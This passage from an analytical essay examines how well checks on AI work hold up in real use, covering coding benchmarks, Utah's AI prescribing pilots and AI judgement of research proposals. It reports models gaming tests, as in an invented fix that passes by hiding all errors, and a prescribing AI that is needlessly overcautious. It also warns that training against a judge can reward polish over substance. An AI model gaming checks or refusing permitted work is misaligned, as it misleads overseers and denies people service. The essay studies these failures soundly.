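A specification of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check, because it is one short statement and many experts know exactly what it should mean. Tan's collection had thousands of specifications, and even after filtering, it relied on a language model's ratings of whether they matched their tasks. A company policy can be even harder to check, because the company may not have written down everything it wants, as with the rule about two gigabytes.

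## Evidence from software development, clinics and other real use

Few organizations have a formal specification of what they want, and most don't train their own models. They buy a model that has already had reward training and decide how much of its work to check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies, found that 70% prompted off-the-shelf models without changing the weights. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before it needed human intervention, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

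Teams do keep checking trained models, but this doesn't show how much the checks achieve. Suppose a clinic reports that 2% of the AI-written prescriptions its patients receive are wrong. The model might be wrong 2% of the time, with a check that catches nothing. It might be wrong 10% of the time, with physicians who catch four errors in five. Or it might be wrong on 10% of patients in general but only 2% of the easy cases that the clinic gives it. Data from real use can't separate the effects of training, checks and choice of task, because an organization chooses all three together and nobody runs the clinic with an untrained model for comparison. Such data can show which errors remain in trained models, and what people do about them when they are responsible for the consequences.

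### Passing the tests and passing review

Automatic checks are easiest to find in software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a report of a problem in one of the projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before it and should still pass.

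These tests can pass bad fixes and fail good ones. In an invented example, a function crashes when it averages an empty list. One model makes the function return zero whenever anything goes wrong. This stops the crash and the tests pass, but the project's maintainer would reject the change because it hides every other error too. Another model handles the empty list properly but fails because the test requires an exact error message that the bug report never mentioned.

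OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, documents the second kind of fault. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Models sometimes pass a faulty test, possibly because they remember the answer. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

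Epoch AI had earlier called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Faulty tasks matter more as models improve, because they can account for a larger share of the remaining failures. If 82 tasks are faulty, they could explain at most a third of a model's failures when it fails 250 tasks, but most of them when it fails 95. OpenAI found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in a replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

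The opposite fault, passing changes that maintainers would reject, matters more to anyone who hopes to do without review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The study used four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 tasks. METR paid the maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The tasks were small, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average.

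The maintainers found faults in code that had already passed tests, which are a common source of training rewards for programming. Their review is the closest example in real software to the theoretical case of a second verifier that misses different errors from the first. The study doesn't show that training on tests caused the faults, since a model without that training might have written worse code.

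In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change using tests that the agent has not seen and a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether the change behaves correctly, leaves existing features intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and in a comparison that Anthropic published in November, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%.

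The difference between 80.9 and 49.1 does not measure the value of review, because the two benchmarks use different tasks, the scores come from different models, and Cognition looked for hard problems. METR's design is better for this purpose because maintainers reviewed the same changes that the tests checked. The FrontierCode score does show that one of the strongest models available, after all its training, still produces changes on difficult tasks that fall short of a maintainer's standard about half the time.

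The benchmark treats the rubric as the right answer, so it doesn't measure how many bad changes a real reviewer would stop. A maintainer with thirty changes waiting may approve some of them.

### A schedule for withdrawing a check

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Physician review decreases in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For a second stage of 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

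The table illustrates this schedule with invented numbers. In this example, each patient gets one prescription, 4% of prescriptions are wrong, a physician recognizes 80% of the wrong ones, and the final sample covers 100 of 1,000 patients.

| Stage | Patients | Wrong prescriptions | Stopped in time | Found afterwards | Missed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
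| Review of every case afterwards | 500 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Weekly sample | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 3.2 | 36.8 |

The share of patients who receive a wrong prescription rises from 0.8% to 4% in the first transition. It stays at 4% after the second, which changes only how many of the errors anyone discovers. Reviewing a case afterwards is still useful, because a physician can correct the treatment and the company can correct the system, but it protects later patients more than the one whose case is reviewed.

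To keep patients as safe after the first transition as before it, the system's own error rate would have to be 0.8% or lower. A hundred patients are too few to establish that. Even if the physicians found no errors and had missed none, the true rate could still be 3%, since a system with that rate makes no errors in 100 cases about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.8% with the same confidence takes about 370 cases without an error.

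Rare errors are even harder to detect. If one patient in 1,000 receives something seriously unsuitable, the first 600 patients have a 45% chance of including such a case. The next 1,000 have a 63% chance, but a one-in-ten sample of them has less than a 10% chance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter rules than the press does. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time, with no missed "hard stops", across hundreds of cases. Weekly reviews follow, and then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under human review. As described, the withdrawal of physician review depends on results and can be reversed, which partly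 answers the objection about 100 patients. Agreement of 95% would still let a fair number of errors through.

The hard stops are fixed rules that block or refer certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. They work like the runtime gates in the agent experiments, and they still apply when the physicians step back. The system can also choose only from approved topical treatments. The pilot therefore withdraws physician review from cases that simpler checks have already narrowed down, and for a condition where mistakes are rarely serious. The office says it is less willing to test uses where errors would do more harm or be harder to undo. Success with acne creams would therefore be weak evidence about riskier drugs.

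Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on over 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Both figures come from the company and predate the pilot, and neither measures how patients fared.

### What an earlier pilot found

In Utah's first prescribing pilot, which has produced some results, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

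Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports data from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. When the AI declined to renew, physicians called 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious.

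Out of 100 requests, the first physician would have questioned six or seven renewals, and about two would still have been in dispute after the second opinion. If the 31% applies to every referral, the AI would also have sent about nine patients to a physician unnecessarily. Its most common error was being too cautious, as with some of the agents trained on rules.

The 97% agreement rate may be too high. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first hesitated, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

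A better comparison is how often physicians disagree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish that baseline, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but the severity of the disagreements also matters. Two physicians may differ over whether to request a blood test first, while a machine with the same disagreement rate occasionally renews a dangerous drug. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents, but said there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

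In April 2026, Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. This argument relied on physician review, regardless of how well the model performed.

Withdrawing that check has been slower than planned. Seven months into the partnership, physicians were still approving every renewal. The state had also begun requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medications before that group could advance, instead of 250 in total. The change is sensible because a good record on blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants. Doctronic's co-founder said that the company could also "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the 91% figure will apply only to an older version, and the new one will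 need its own period of review.

Accountability is another reason, besides accuracy, to keep a person involved. Every prescription in these pilots goes out under the licence of a physician, who remains responsible for it. A more accurate model would reduce the burden of that responsibility, but someone would still need to take it on.

### Work that nobody can check reliably

The real test of a research proposal is to do the research, which may take months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models can judge AI safety proposals. They asked experienced researchers to score proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly about which proposal was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human.

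Choosing at random between two proposals gives even odds of picking the one that experts prefer. Following the model's verdict raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, and following a human researcher's raises them to about 3.3 to 1. The model's figure is uncertain, because it matched the experts on 55 of the 92 pairs and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. It was also the best of the models tested. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results give no sign that general progress has improved this kind of judgement, though there are too few pairs to establish that newer models are worse at the task.

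The labels have limits too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. And the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with human researchers' papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals, which covered four research areas, from literature that stopped in 2025. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This suggests that the models were not generally finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

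The same reviewers found the smallest gap between the AI proposals and the human papers in presentation, and the largest in expected success. Part of the second gap may come from the comparison, since the human papers had been selected for publication and the proposals had not been through any similar selection. The pattern is still awkward for anyone who wants to automate the checking, because presentation is what a quick reader notices first.

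Reward training doesn't easily avoid this problem, because it also needs a verifier. Baig and colleagues point out that automating safety research will require teaching models to do tasks that are hard to verify. If the judge consistently prefers polished proposals, training against it may do little except make the proposals more polished.
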